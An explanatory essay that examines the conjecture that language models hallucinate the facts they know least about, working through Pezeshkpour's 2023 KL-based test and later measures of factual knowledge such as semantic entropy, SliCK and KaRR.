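# Do language models hallucinate the facts they know least about? The conjecture and how to test it

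## What the conjecture says

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text a user gives it. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many people now use them to look things up. Most of the answers are right, but some are false and sound just as confident. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about an obscure person. When asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to respond only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. His birthday is in autumn. Models also make errors about much better-known people, such as Harry Shearer, who voices many characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bass player in *This Is Spinal Tap*. In *Why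 DO large language models hallucinate?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a short biography from Google's AI Overviews that identified Shearer as British and his Spinal Tap character as David Stanhill. Shearer is American, and the character is Derek Smalls. AI Overviews draws on search results as well as a model, so the error may not come from the model's training alone. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer but hypothetical example, in which a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears near his name in training text, instead of Honolulu.

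A common explanation for hallucination is that a model makes things up when it has little information. In *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Pouya Pezeshkpour (2023) conjectured that "hallucinated facts are typically those that the model has less information about" and tested this, with mixed results. Kalai's birthday fits the conjecture well, since few documents can have mentioned it, but Shearer's nationality and Obama's birthplace fit it badly, unless "information" means something other than the amount of text on a subject.

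### From a prompt to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(score of i) / Σ exp(score of j), summed over every token j

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), works through an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should have a high probability, and after "Charles"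 is added, so should "Darwin".

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling, which is more common, picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about a third of the time. A setting called temperature divides the scores before softmax, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Sampling can lead one model to give three different birthdays for the same man. If no date is much more probable than the others, each draw is likely to produce a different one, and nothing in the procedure checks the date against a record.

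The scores depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of them. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the training program runs through the text and at each position changes the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Training on a sentence that says Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* therefore makes "Virginia" a little more probable after the book's title. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer. The conjecture is about parametric knowledge, which is whatever a model can draw from its weights alone, without a search engine or a document in its prompt.

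### Facts, wrong answers and abstentions

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for instance (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). Cheang and colleagues take such triples from Wikidata, a public database. They turn the subject and relation into an unfinished sentence and treat the object as its correct ending. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) takes its facts from Wikipedia's prose and defines them more loosely, as propositions that connect two entities, because the relation in a real sentence can be too complex for a single label.

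An answer can fail in several ways, only some of which are hallucinations. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions, sorts answers into four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain of the value counts as not attempted, which most of the literature calls an abstention.

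Here, a hallucination is a false statement of fact that the model presents as true. Many studies use a cruder test and count every answer that doesn't match the reference. This counts some correct answers as hallucinations, because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, the list of accepted answers may lack a valid alternative name. The same paper warns against assuming that a wrong answer must be a random guess. Models also repeat popular misconceptions, which appear many times in their training data.

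Studies also define "hallucination rate" differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines the other 10. Dividing the wrong answers by all questions gives a rate of 30%. Jackson and colleagues divide them by all responses that were not fully correct, which gives 30 out of 40, or 75%. One of the rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026), another benchmark, leaves abstentions out of the denominator, and a calculation of that form gives 30 out of 90, or 33%.

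The distinction between error and abstention matters for the conjecture because a model with no information about a fact could decline to answer. The model that knows the most also need not be the one that makes things up least often. On the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, answering 68% of the questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

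### Entropy, KL divergence and calibration

To test the conjecture one needs a number for how much information a model has about a fact, and several candidates start from the probabilities described above. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If a model gives each of four possible birthplaces a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one of them 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

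*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested whether low entropy indicates knowledge by drawing 200 answers to each question. The hypothesis was that a model's answers agree when it knows the fact and vary when it does not. Entropy helped predict which questions the model got right, but it was unreliable as a general measure because larger models often gave many different correct answers. Entropy also does not depend on which answer is most probable, a simpler problem that Pezeshkpour recognised. A model that gives Paris a probability of 0.97 as Marie Curie's birthplace can have the same entropy as one that gives 0.97 to Warsaw, the correct answer.

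KL divergence compares two distributions over the same options:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

If P gives two cities 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.53 bits, so the order matters. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. Pezeshkpour used it to compare a model's predictions before and after it received a fact, reasoning that a fact the model already knew should change its predictions little.

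A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a much weaker property than knowledge. A model that gave each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365 of being Kalai's birthday would be perfectly calibrated but know nothing about the date, and if it had to name one, it would be wrong 364 times in 365. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) similarly contrasts perfect calibration, which a model can approach by producing random factual claims, with KL divergence from the training text, which no one can expect to bring close to zero.

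### Two readings

Pezeshkpour's sentence can be read in two ways, and discussions of hallucination often switch between them. On the *rate reading*, a model hallucinates at a higher rate when asked about facts on which it has little information. On the *share reading*, most hallucinations are about such facts. His word "typically" suggests the share reading, but the usual experiments, which compare error rates on rare and common subjects, provide evidence about the rate reading.

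The two can come apart, because the share also depends on what people ask. Take 1,000 questions, with invented error rates, and let the popularity of the subject stand in for the amount of information:

| Subject of the question | Questions | Error rate | Errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular entities | 900 | 5% | 45 | 60% |
| Rare entities | 100 | 30% | 30 | 40% |

The rate reading is true because the model is six times as likely to make an error about a rare entity, but the share reading is false because 60% of the errors are about popular ones. With these error rates, rare entities would account for most of the errors only if they made up more than a seventh of the questions. More generally, if the error rate is *k* times as high for rare entities, they account for most of the errors only when their share of the questions exceeds 1/(1 + *k*).

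Cheang and colleagues sorted subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views and found that LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, completed 5% of the sentences correctly in the least viewed group and 52% in the most viewed. They count every wrong completion as a hallucination, so the hallucination rates are 95% and 48%. This is good support for the rate reading, at least for this model, but the ratio is only about two to one. If users asked about just these two groups, the popular subjects would account for most of the errors once they made up about two thirds of the questions. Cheang and colleagues similarly conclude that if people mostly ask about popular subjects, errors of the Obama-in-Chicago sort may be a substantial part of what users meet in practice. Page views can't show whether people do mostly ask about popular subjects, because they measure what people read on Wikipedia, not what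 they ask a model.

Even with a complete log of users' questions, sorting errors by entity can make the share reading look worse than it is, because popular entities can have poorly documented facts. Thousands of documents discuss Obama, but very few name his primary-school teachers. An error about one of those teachers would go into the "popular" row of the table, although the model may have had almost no information about them. A fair test therefore has to measure the information about each fact separately.

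### Three senses of "little information"

Researchers disagree about what to measure. Calderon and colleagues use the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Saying that a model has little information about this fact could mean at least three things.

The fact may have been *rarely read*, meaning that few documents in the training text mention the gig. This is a property of the data, so one can check it by counting documents, without running the model. The fact may also be *not stored*. Calderon and colleagues treat a fact as stored, or encoded, if the model can produce it in a context close to the one where the fact probably appeared in training, for example when given the source article up to the club's name. If the model fails even there, they call this an empty shelf. Finally, the fact may be stored but *not retrievable* by an ordinary question, which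 they call a lost key. For example, a model may correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

Facts that are rare in the training data are often the ones a model fails to store, but not always. A model may store a fact that appeared only a few times, and a small model may fail to store one that appeared often. The remedies also differ: more text on the subject for a fact that was rare in the training data, perhaps a larger model for one that was not stored, and better training after the pretraining stage or more computation before the answer for one that was stored but not recalled.

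In explaining factual errors, some researchers emphasize rarity in the training text, others the limits of data and memory, and others retrieval. Each of these explanations is compatible with the conjecture under some sense of "information". Two others fit it less well. In one, a stronger association crowds out the right answer, as Chicago does Honolulu, even though the model may hold plenty of information about the subject. In the other, the model does lack information, but this explains only why it cannot answer correctly, and the fault is that it answers at all. Pezeshkpour's measure does not distinguish between the senses of "information". It uses the probabilities that follow a particular prompt, so a fact the model never stored may look the same as one it stored but cannot reach from that prompt.

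## The first direct test of the conjecture, in 2023

Researchers had usually measured a model's knowledge by giving it a sentence with a blank, such as "Barack Obama is married to ...", and checking how high the correct word ranked among its predictions. Pezeshkpour objected that ranks depend heavily on the wording of the sentence and ignore most of the probability distribution. The correct answer can rank first with a probability of 0.97 or 0.3, but the model with 0.97 presumably knows the fact much better. He wanted a graded score, so he measured how much the model's predictions change when someone supplies the fact.

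### Comparing predictions before and after

The procedure starts with P, the model's probabilities for the word that fills the blank. The experimenter then supplies the fact, which Pezeshkpour calls "instilling" it, and takes the new probabilities, Q. In explicit instillation the fact goes into the prompt: "Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama. Barack Obama is married to ...". In implicit instillation the experimenter fine-tunes the model on the fact, which means training it a little further so that the weights themselves change. Either way, there are two scores to compute:

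entropy score = H(P) − H(Q)

KL score = KL(P‖Q)

On both, a higher score means the model knew less. The paper prints the KL formula with a minus sign in front of the sum, which would make every score zero or negative. It reports no negative scores, so the minus sign must be a mistake.

The two scores can conflict sharply. Suppose a blank has three possible answers, the first of which is correct, and after reading the fact a model gives them probabilities Q = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The table compares two models that might have started with different probabilities before reading the fact. It uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

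| Model before it reads the fact | P | H(P) | Entropy score | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, leaning towards the correct answer | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Confident in a wrong answer | (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | 0.39 | 0.28 | 3.98 |

The confidently wrong model looks better informed when measured by entropy, because its distribution was already narrow. Its KL score is four times the unsure model's, because 90% of its probability was on an answer that has almost no probability under Q. This difference matters for a study of hallucination, because the score has to detect confident wrong answers.

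KL can also give misleading scores. If a model sticks to its wrong answer after reading the correct one, P and Q are almost the same and the score is close to zero, as it would be for a model that already knew the fact. A relation with several correct answers causes the opposite error, a high score for a model that already knows the answers. Suppose a country has four neighbours, and a model knows them all and gives each a probability of 0.25. If the prompt names one neighbour and the model moves to 0.97 for that one and 0.01 for each of the others, the KL score is about 2.1 nats, more than twice that of the unsure model in the table.

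Closed models need an approximation as well, because their owners may release only the most probable tokens. Pezeshkpour takes the top *k* tokens before and after the fact, merges the two lists and adds one entry for all other words. In each case, he divides the missing probability equally among the entries without a figure. Suppose *k* is 2 and the blank is Marie Curie's birthplace. Before the fact, the model gives Paris 0.60 and Warsaw 0.25, and afterwards it gives Warsaw 0.95 and Kraków 0.02. The merged list has four entries: Paris, Warsaw, Kraków and "other". Before the fact, Kraków and "other" share the missing 0.15, and after it, Paris and "other" share the missing 0.03. The KL score is 2.1 nats. If the model's real probability for Paris after reading the fact were 0.0001 instead of 0.015, the score would be about 5. The approximation can therefore shrink the largest scores, so comparing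 a closed model's scores with an open one's makes little sense.

### Checking the scores on BERT and T5

Nobody knows how much a model knows about a given fact, so Pezeshkpour created differences in knowledge artificially. He used BERT and T5, two older Google models that can fill in blanks, and picked facts on which they did poorly. He then shortened the sentences stating those facts by different amounts. One fact kept its full sentence ("John is married to", with "Niki" as the answer), another lost a word, and the last kept only the person's name. After fine-tuning the models on these sentences, he tested them on the full versions. A good measure of knowledge should rank the facts learned from fuller sentences as better known.

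The KL score correctly identified the fact the model should know better in 74.5% of pairs for BERT and 67.8% for T5. The entropy score was right in 72.2% and 66.4% of pairs, and ranking in only 51.6% and 30.9%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so ranking was about as good as chance for BERT and worse than chance for T5, possibly because tied ranks counted as errors. The two new scores clearly do better, at least for knowledge that comes from fine-tuning. KL's lead over entropy is small, though, and the experiment was not designed to create confidently wrong models, where the two scores should differ most.

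He also compared the two ways of supplying a fact. The explicit and implicit scores correlated strongly in both models, more so in T5. They disagreed on some facts, mostly about locations or languages, such as a country's capital or official language. The comparison mattered because he could not fine-tune InstructGPT, one of the two models in the hallucination test, and had to put the facts in its prompt.

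### Paragraphs about 500 popular entities

For the hallucination test, Pezeshkpour chose 500 of the most popular people and things in T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikidata triples to the abstracts of Wikipedia articles, and collected 5,175 facts about them. He asked two models to "Write a paragraph about" each entity: InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, and FLAN-T5, a version of T5 with similar training.

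A classifier then compared each fact with the paragraph and labelled the fact as appeared, absent or hallucinated. If a paragraph about Marie Curie said she was born in Paris, the fact (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) would count as hallucinated, and its score would measure how much the model knew about her true birthplace. The method can only find errors about facts on the list, so an invented prize would go unnoticed unless it replaced a real one in T-REx.

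Pezeshkpour trained the classifier on 5,000 examples. He made the hallucinated ones by replacing a fact's object with a random object of the same relation. The classifier was right on 90.4% of test examples. On the generated paragraphs, he kept only the labels it gave with more than 95% confidence, and had three people check 100 facts for each label and model. The checkers agreed with 82% of the hallucinated labels for InstructGPT and 81% for FLAN-T5, so up to 19% of the supposed hallucinations were mislabeled. If these mistakes were random, they would make a real difference between hallucinated and correct facts look smaller, but they would not reverse it.

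### Results by relation

Pezeshkpour averaged the scores separately for each relation and label. He reported that the conjecture held for most kinds of relation, with the models knowing more about the facts they got right, but that it failed where the object was a location, with the models knowing more about the facts they hallucinated. For example, InstructGPT's average KL score on occupations was 0.12 for the facts that appeared and 0.37 for the hallucinated ones, as the conjecture predicts. On countries of citizenship the order was reversed, with an average of 2.00 for the facts that appeared and 0.58 for the hallucinated ones.

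Counting all the relations that have both averages gives weaker support than this summary suggests. The table shows how many of these relations had a higher score for the hallucinated facts, which means less knowledge. "Diplomatic relation" is counted with the other relations, although its object is a country.

| | KL, location as object | KL, other relations | KL, all | Entropy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
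| InstructGPT | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| FLAN-T5 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 7 | 10 of 17 | 6 of 17 |

By KL, the better of the two scores, the prediction holds in 19 of 37 relations when the two models are combined, which is about what chance would give. Even FLAN-T5's 10 out of 17 could easily be chance, since a fair coin would do at least as well 31% of the time. The reversal for locations appears in InstructGPT but not in FLAN-T5, where the location relations split evenly. By entropy, the prediction holds in 20 of 37 relations, but the models differ. InstructGPT's results support it fairly well, while FLAN-T5's mostly go against it.

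The count gives tiny differences, such as InstructGPT's 0.025 against 0.028 for genres, the same weight as large ones. FLAN-T5 has a few very large differences in the predicted direction, including 0.49 for correct facts and 13.14 for hallucinated ones about the original language of a work. These might be good evidence, but Pezeshkpour does not report how many facts lie behind each average, how widely their scores vary or whether any difference is statistically significant. The 5,175 facts cover more than thirty relations, or about 150 per relation on average. The classifier then divides them by label and discards the uncertain cases, so some of the averages could rest on a handful of facts.

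The same gap affects his claim that some relations resist hallucination. For instance, InstructGPT produced no hallucinated facts about where an organisation has its headquarters. He takes this as a sign of resistance, but the reason may only be that the 500 entities included few organisations.

### Why locations might look different

The odd result for locations may arise because the KL score assumes that models accept what they read. Pezeshkpour looked for cases where the correct answer was not among a model's top five predictions even after the prompt had stated it. In both models, about 80% of these cases involved locations or languages. If InstructGPT strongly predicted a wrong city and its predictions barely changed when the prompt gave the right one, its KL score would be low, and the fact would seem well known. On this explanation, the model did not know more about the locations it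 hallucinated. The paper does not test this explanation, which also would not account for FLAN-T5, since that model had the same problem with locations but showed no overall reversal.

The kind of relation may also affect hallucination directly. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models about invented subjects, for example which constellation the star "Bolo-03459" belongs to. The models should have had no information about these subjects, so the right response was always to decline. They tended to answer more often when the relation was more nearly linear, meaning that one formula, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, approximately converts the model's internal representation of any subject into that of its object. Across 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the hallucination rate ranged from 0.58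 to 0.84, depending on the model.

Lu and colleagues suggest that such a formula makes it easy for a model to produce a plausible answer for a subject it has never encountered. They have not shown that this is the cause, and they note that relations also differ in how concentrated their plausible answers are, which makes some easier to guess. Whatever the cause, their result supports Pezeshkpour's decision to compare facts within each relation. If he had pooled all the facts, he could have mistaken a difference between citizenships and occupations for an effect of knowledge.

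### What the choice of facts left out

The conjecture predicts that models hallucinate most where they have little information, but the test covered few such cases. All 500 entities were popular, and most of the facts were probably prominent too, because T-REx takes them from the abstracts of Wikipedia articles. The sample therefore probably included few obscure facts about famous people, such as the names of Obama's primary-school teachers. InstructGPT's scores are consistent with this, since most of its averages for facts that appeared were below 0.5. If nearly all the facts in a sample are well known, even a strong link between knowledge and hallucination may be hard to see.

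Asking for a paragraph instead of an answer may have narrowed the range further, because a model that writes freely can leave out what it doesn't know. Pezeshkpour reports that, except in a few relations involving locations and languages, the models knew significantly less about the absent facts than about the others. His averages only partly support this, with absent facts having a higher KL score than hallucinated ones in 5 of 11 relations for InstructGPT and 6 of 12 for FLAN-T5. Where the models did skip the facts they knew least about, those facts were missing from the comparison between correct and hallucinated ones, and the test would have understated the evidence for the conjecture.

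The comparison is relevant mainly to the rate reading of the conjecture. If the hallucinated facts had scored consistently higher, that would have suggested that error rates rise as information falls. Testing the share reading requires knowing how many of the hallucinated facts had little information behind them, which averages by relation can't show.

Both models are also long out of date. OpenAI told developers to switch from text-davinci-003 to a successor by 4 January 2024, so anyone repeating the test would have to use a different model. Pezeshkpour called his results on hallucination "promising". That is a fair description of the method, but it overstates the support for the conjecture, because on his own preferred score the test neither confirms the conjecture nor gives good grounds to reject it.

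### Later uses of the method

No later study appears to have repeated the hallucination test, but several have used the same kind of before-and-after comparison. The closest, *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024), cites Pezeshkpour and examines how easily a statement in the prompt can sway a model. It computes the divergence in the other direction, as KL(Q‖P). In the three-answer example, this gives 0.42 for the unsure model and 2.85 for the confidently wrong one, so the two models rank in the same order. The paper defines an entity's "susceptibility" as the average divergence over 600 statements, only about six of which mention the entity.

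Du and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, so they could compare the scores with exposure. In their main model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of 122 open-ended questions and 61 of 122 yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell as the entity and the answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the rank correlation was only −0.23. Entities that often appeared with the answer tended to have low scores, while those that rarely did had scores ranging from low to high. The score is therefore somewhat related to exposure, but it would be a poor substitute for counting documents. They did not test whether susceptible entities attract more hallucinations.

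*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, by Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), addresses the problem that a text can have several correct continuations. A model that is uncertain about the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks knowledge, but uncertainty after "Vänern is" can arise because many continuations are good. The researchers put one of the model's own candidate words into the prompt, repeated the original text and checked whether the model now copied the word. They expected more copying when the model lacked knowledge. To judge the results, they counted uncertainty as a lack of knowledge if a much larger model was confident about the next word at the same point in the text.

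The method distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty on LLaMA models with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It failed on Pythia models. The method also depended on a marker that made the hint look like a separate document. Without the marker, the AUC in one comparison fell from 0.68 to 0.56. Pezeshkpour's prompts put the fact directly before the blank, so some of the change he measured may reflect how the hint was presented rather than what the model had learned.

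Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, make the more basic criticism that KL scores measure the size of a change but not its direction. A statement that moves a model away from the correct answer can score as high as one that moves the model towards it. Their alternative measures movement towards a chosen target. In its simplest form, it is the target's probability after the statement minus its probability before. With the correct answer as the target, the unsure model in the three-answer example scores 0.38 and the confidently wrong one 0.93. A model that ignores the statement still scores zero, as it does under KL, but its starting probability for the correct answer would show whether it already knew the fact.

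Researchers still use KL, sometimes with a second measure that shows the direction of the change. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reduces each distribution to three probabilities, for the correct answer, one chosen wrong answer and everything else, and computes the divergence between the predictions with and without an outside assertion. It also reports the change in the negative log-probability of the correct answer, which rises when the assertion makes that answer less likely.

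## Other ways to measure what a model knows about a fact

Pezeshkpour's KL score measures how much a model's predictions change when it is given the fact. Most other measures don't give the model the fact. Researchers instead look at the model's probability for the right answer, compare several of its answers to the same question, examine its internal values, or count how often the subject appeared in the training text. The results often conflict, so whether the conjecture seems true can depend on the measure.

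### Ranking the right answer

LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) is an early and widely used version of the fill-in-the-blank test that Pezeshkpour wanted to replace. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced it, on the assumption that a model has more factual knowledge if it ranks the right words higher within a fixed vocabulary. Some studies report how often the right word ranks first or in the top ten. Others, including *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), also report the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

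Pezeshkpour noticed that ranks depend on the wording, but *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) had already tested this by negating LAMA's sentences and, separately, by putting a wrong word in front of them, as in "Talk? Birds can ...". The paper's subtitle, "Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly", describes the kind of mistake that resulted. Researchers can search for the wording that gives the best scores, but *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) warns that this may overfit the prompt to the test's answers. If many of the people in a test were born in London, a prompt that makes the model favour London will score well even if the model doesn't know where each person was born.

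Even with a fixed sentence, a model can rank the right answer highly by guessing. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, give the example of the French actor Jean Marais, whose native language a model could guess from his name. To test the effect of guessing, they took true facts and replaced the objects with wrong ones that GPT2-XL, an old OpenAI model, tended to predict for that relation whatever the subject. A test that counted a fact as known if its object ranked first accepted 3.8% of both the false and the true facts. A top-ten rule accepted 64% of the false facts and only 17% of the true ones. The researchers deliberately chose wrong objects that the model was likely to predict, so ordinary wrong answers should be accepted less often, but the relation alone can evidently give an object a high rank.

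### The probability of the right answer

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word. In bits, a probability of 0.5 gives a surprisal of 1, a probability of 0.01 gives 6.6, and certainty gives 0. If the right answer has low surprisal, the model presumably knows the fact. Surface-form competition, which Katz (2026) discusses in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, complicates this measure. "Paris" and "PARIS" are the same answer but different tokens, so they split its probability. Each form of a right answer with several common forms can therefore have higher surprisal than a wrong answer with only one.

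When an answer has several tokens, the usual method is to multiply their probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If "Charles" has a probability of 0.8 and "Darwin" then has 0.95, the full name has 0.76. Every extra token lowers the product, which penalises long names, so many studies use the geometric mean instead. For a two-token name, this is the square root of the product, here 0.87.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which these scores conflict. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The geometric mean did slightly worse, moving "BMW Group" above "Volvo".

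They also tried P(True), a measure from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The researcher proposes an answer, asks the model whether it is true and records the probability the model gives to the word "True". "Volvo Buses" scored 0.98, so the model seemed to recognise an answer that it would almost never produce. But the wrong answer "BMW Group" also scored 0.98. Still, in every combination of three open models and four relations, P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the probability of the answer itself did.

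Probabilities are also a poor way to compare what different models know. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. On entities that appear often in that data, the models answered 87%, 88% and 92% of the questions correctly, but their average length-adjusted probabilities were 73%, 32% and 60%. The probabilities alone would suggest that the middle model knows far less than the smallest one. Changing the prompt can also raise a model's probabilities without making it more accurate. When Ye and colleagues told the smallest model to reason step by step about news from after its release, its average probability rose from 28% to 53%, while its accuracy fell from 34% to 32%.

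### Combining many phrasings

A single prompt can misrepresent what a model knows. Dong and colleagues found that Alpaca-7B completed a prompt about William Shakespeare's job with "playwright", but answered "boatman" when the prompt called him the Swan of Avon. Their own measure, KaRR (Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio), combines the probabilities from many names for the subject and object and several wordings of the relation. It then compares the total with two baselines:

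KaRR = √( P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) )

Here *s*, *r* and *o* are the subject, relation and object. The first ratio measures how much more probable the object becomes when the prompt specifies the relation, and the second measures how much more probable it becomes when the prompt specifies the subject.

Suppose "playwright" has a probability of 0.30 after prompts about Shakespeare's job, 0.01 after prompts about Shakespeare in general, and 0.005 after prompts about the jobs of people in general. The ratios are 30 and 60, and KaRR is 42. For Marais's native language, "French" might have a probability of 0.6 after the full prompt, 0.1 when the prompt leaves out the relation, and 0.2 when it leaves out the subject. The ratios are 6 and 3, and KaRR is 4.2. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its score is above 22. They chose this threshold so that, in a sample of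 200 facts, the share counted as known by GPT2-XL would match the share that human raters had found.

The correction for guessing lowers the scores of common answers. With the same baselines, a model that was completely certain Marais spoke French would score √(10 × 5), or about 7, and still fail. To check KaRR as a whole, Dong and colleagues had people write about ten prompts for each of 410 facts and rate GPT2-XL's replies. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.43 for KaRR, 0.32 for averaging the probabilities over many prompts, and 0.17 for LAMA's first-place rule. KaRR is clearly an improvement, but the agreement is moderate and was measured on only one small model. KaRR also requires many runs for every fact and access to the model's probabilities, which closed models may not provide.

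### Agreement between sampled answers

Measuring entropy doesn't require knowing the right answer, because entropy depends only on how much a model's answers vary. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* judged it unreliable for larger models, but based this on programming problems, where the larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. On trivia questions, entropy was lower on average when the model was right. The objection is weaker for facts than for code, because a question about a birthplace, for example, has only one right answer.

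Ordinary entropy, though, counts "Warsaw" and "She was born in Warsaw" as different answers, even if they mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers before they compute the entropy. They draw ten answers and use a second model to check which pairs imply each other, given the question. Answers that do go into the same group. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups.

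A discrete version for closed models replaces each group's probability with the fraction of sampled answers in that group. If eight of ten answers mean Warsaw and two mean Paris, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy and 0.70 for P(True). The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly. When LLaMA 2 Chat 70B dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others, the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

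A more serious limitation for testing the conjecture is that semantic entropy, like ordinary entropy, misses errors that a model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not suited to these errors. They designed it to find what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and they attribute these to a lack of knowledge.

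### Grades from repeated questions

If the right answer is available, the simplest approach is to ask the question repeatedly and count how often the model gives that answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) based a set of grades called SliCK on this approach in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question into ten prompts, each with a different random set of four example questions and answers. For each prompt, they took one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per fact. The table shows their grades, with examples and results for a version of Google's PaLM 2.

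| Grade | Rule | Example | Right answer | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | 23% |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is right, but some sampled ones are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | 17% |
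| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | 36% |

The last example shows that the result depends heavily on the question and the marking. Several American towns are named Benedict, and because Gekhman and colleagues required an exact match, they would have marked even "Minnesota", the state that contains Hubbard County, as wrong.

They checked the grades by training the model further on other facts and then testing it. The model answered at most 3.2% of the "unknown" questions correctly. When they instead used low P(True) scores to choose the same number of "unknown" questions, the model answered more of them correctly, so P(True) was worse at identifying questions the model could not answer. This is consistent with the good results for P(True) in *Inside-Out*, because SliCK and the later test both require the model to produce an answer, whereas P(True)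 requires it only to recognise one.

Whether a fact counts as weakly known or unknown depends on how many answers one samples. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly each time, perhaps by guessing, would have an 80% chance of doing so at least once in 160 samples. *Inside-Out* shows the same effect with real models. Their greedy answers were right for 21% of the questions on average, but a set of 1,000 samples contained a right answer for 44%. Researchers still use the grades. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), for example, sets aside highly known facts to see whether further training makes a model forget them.

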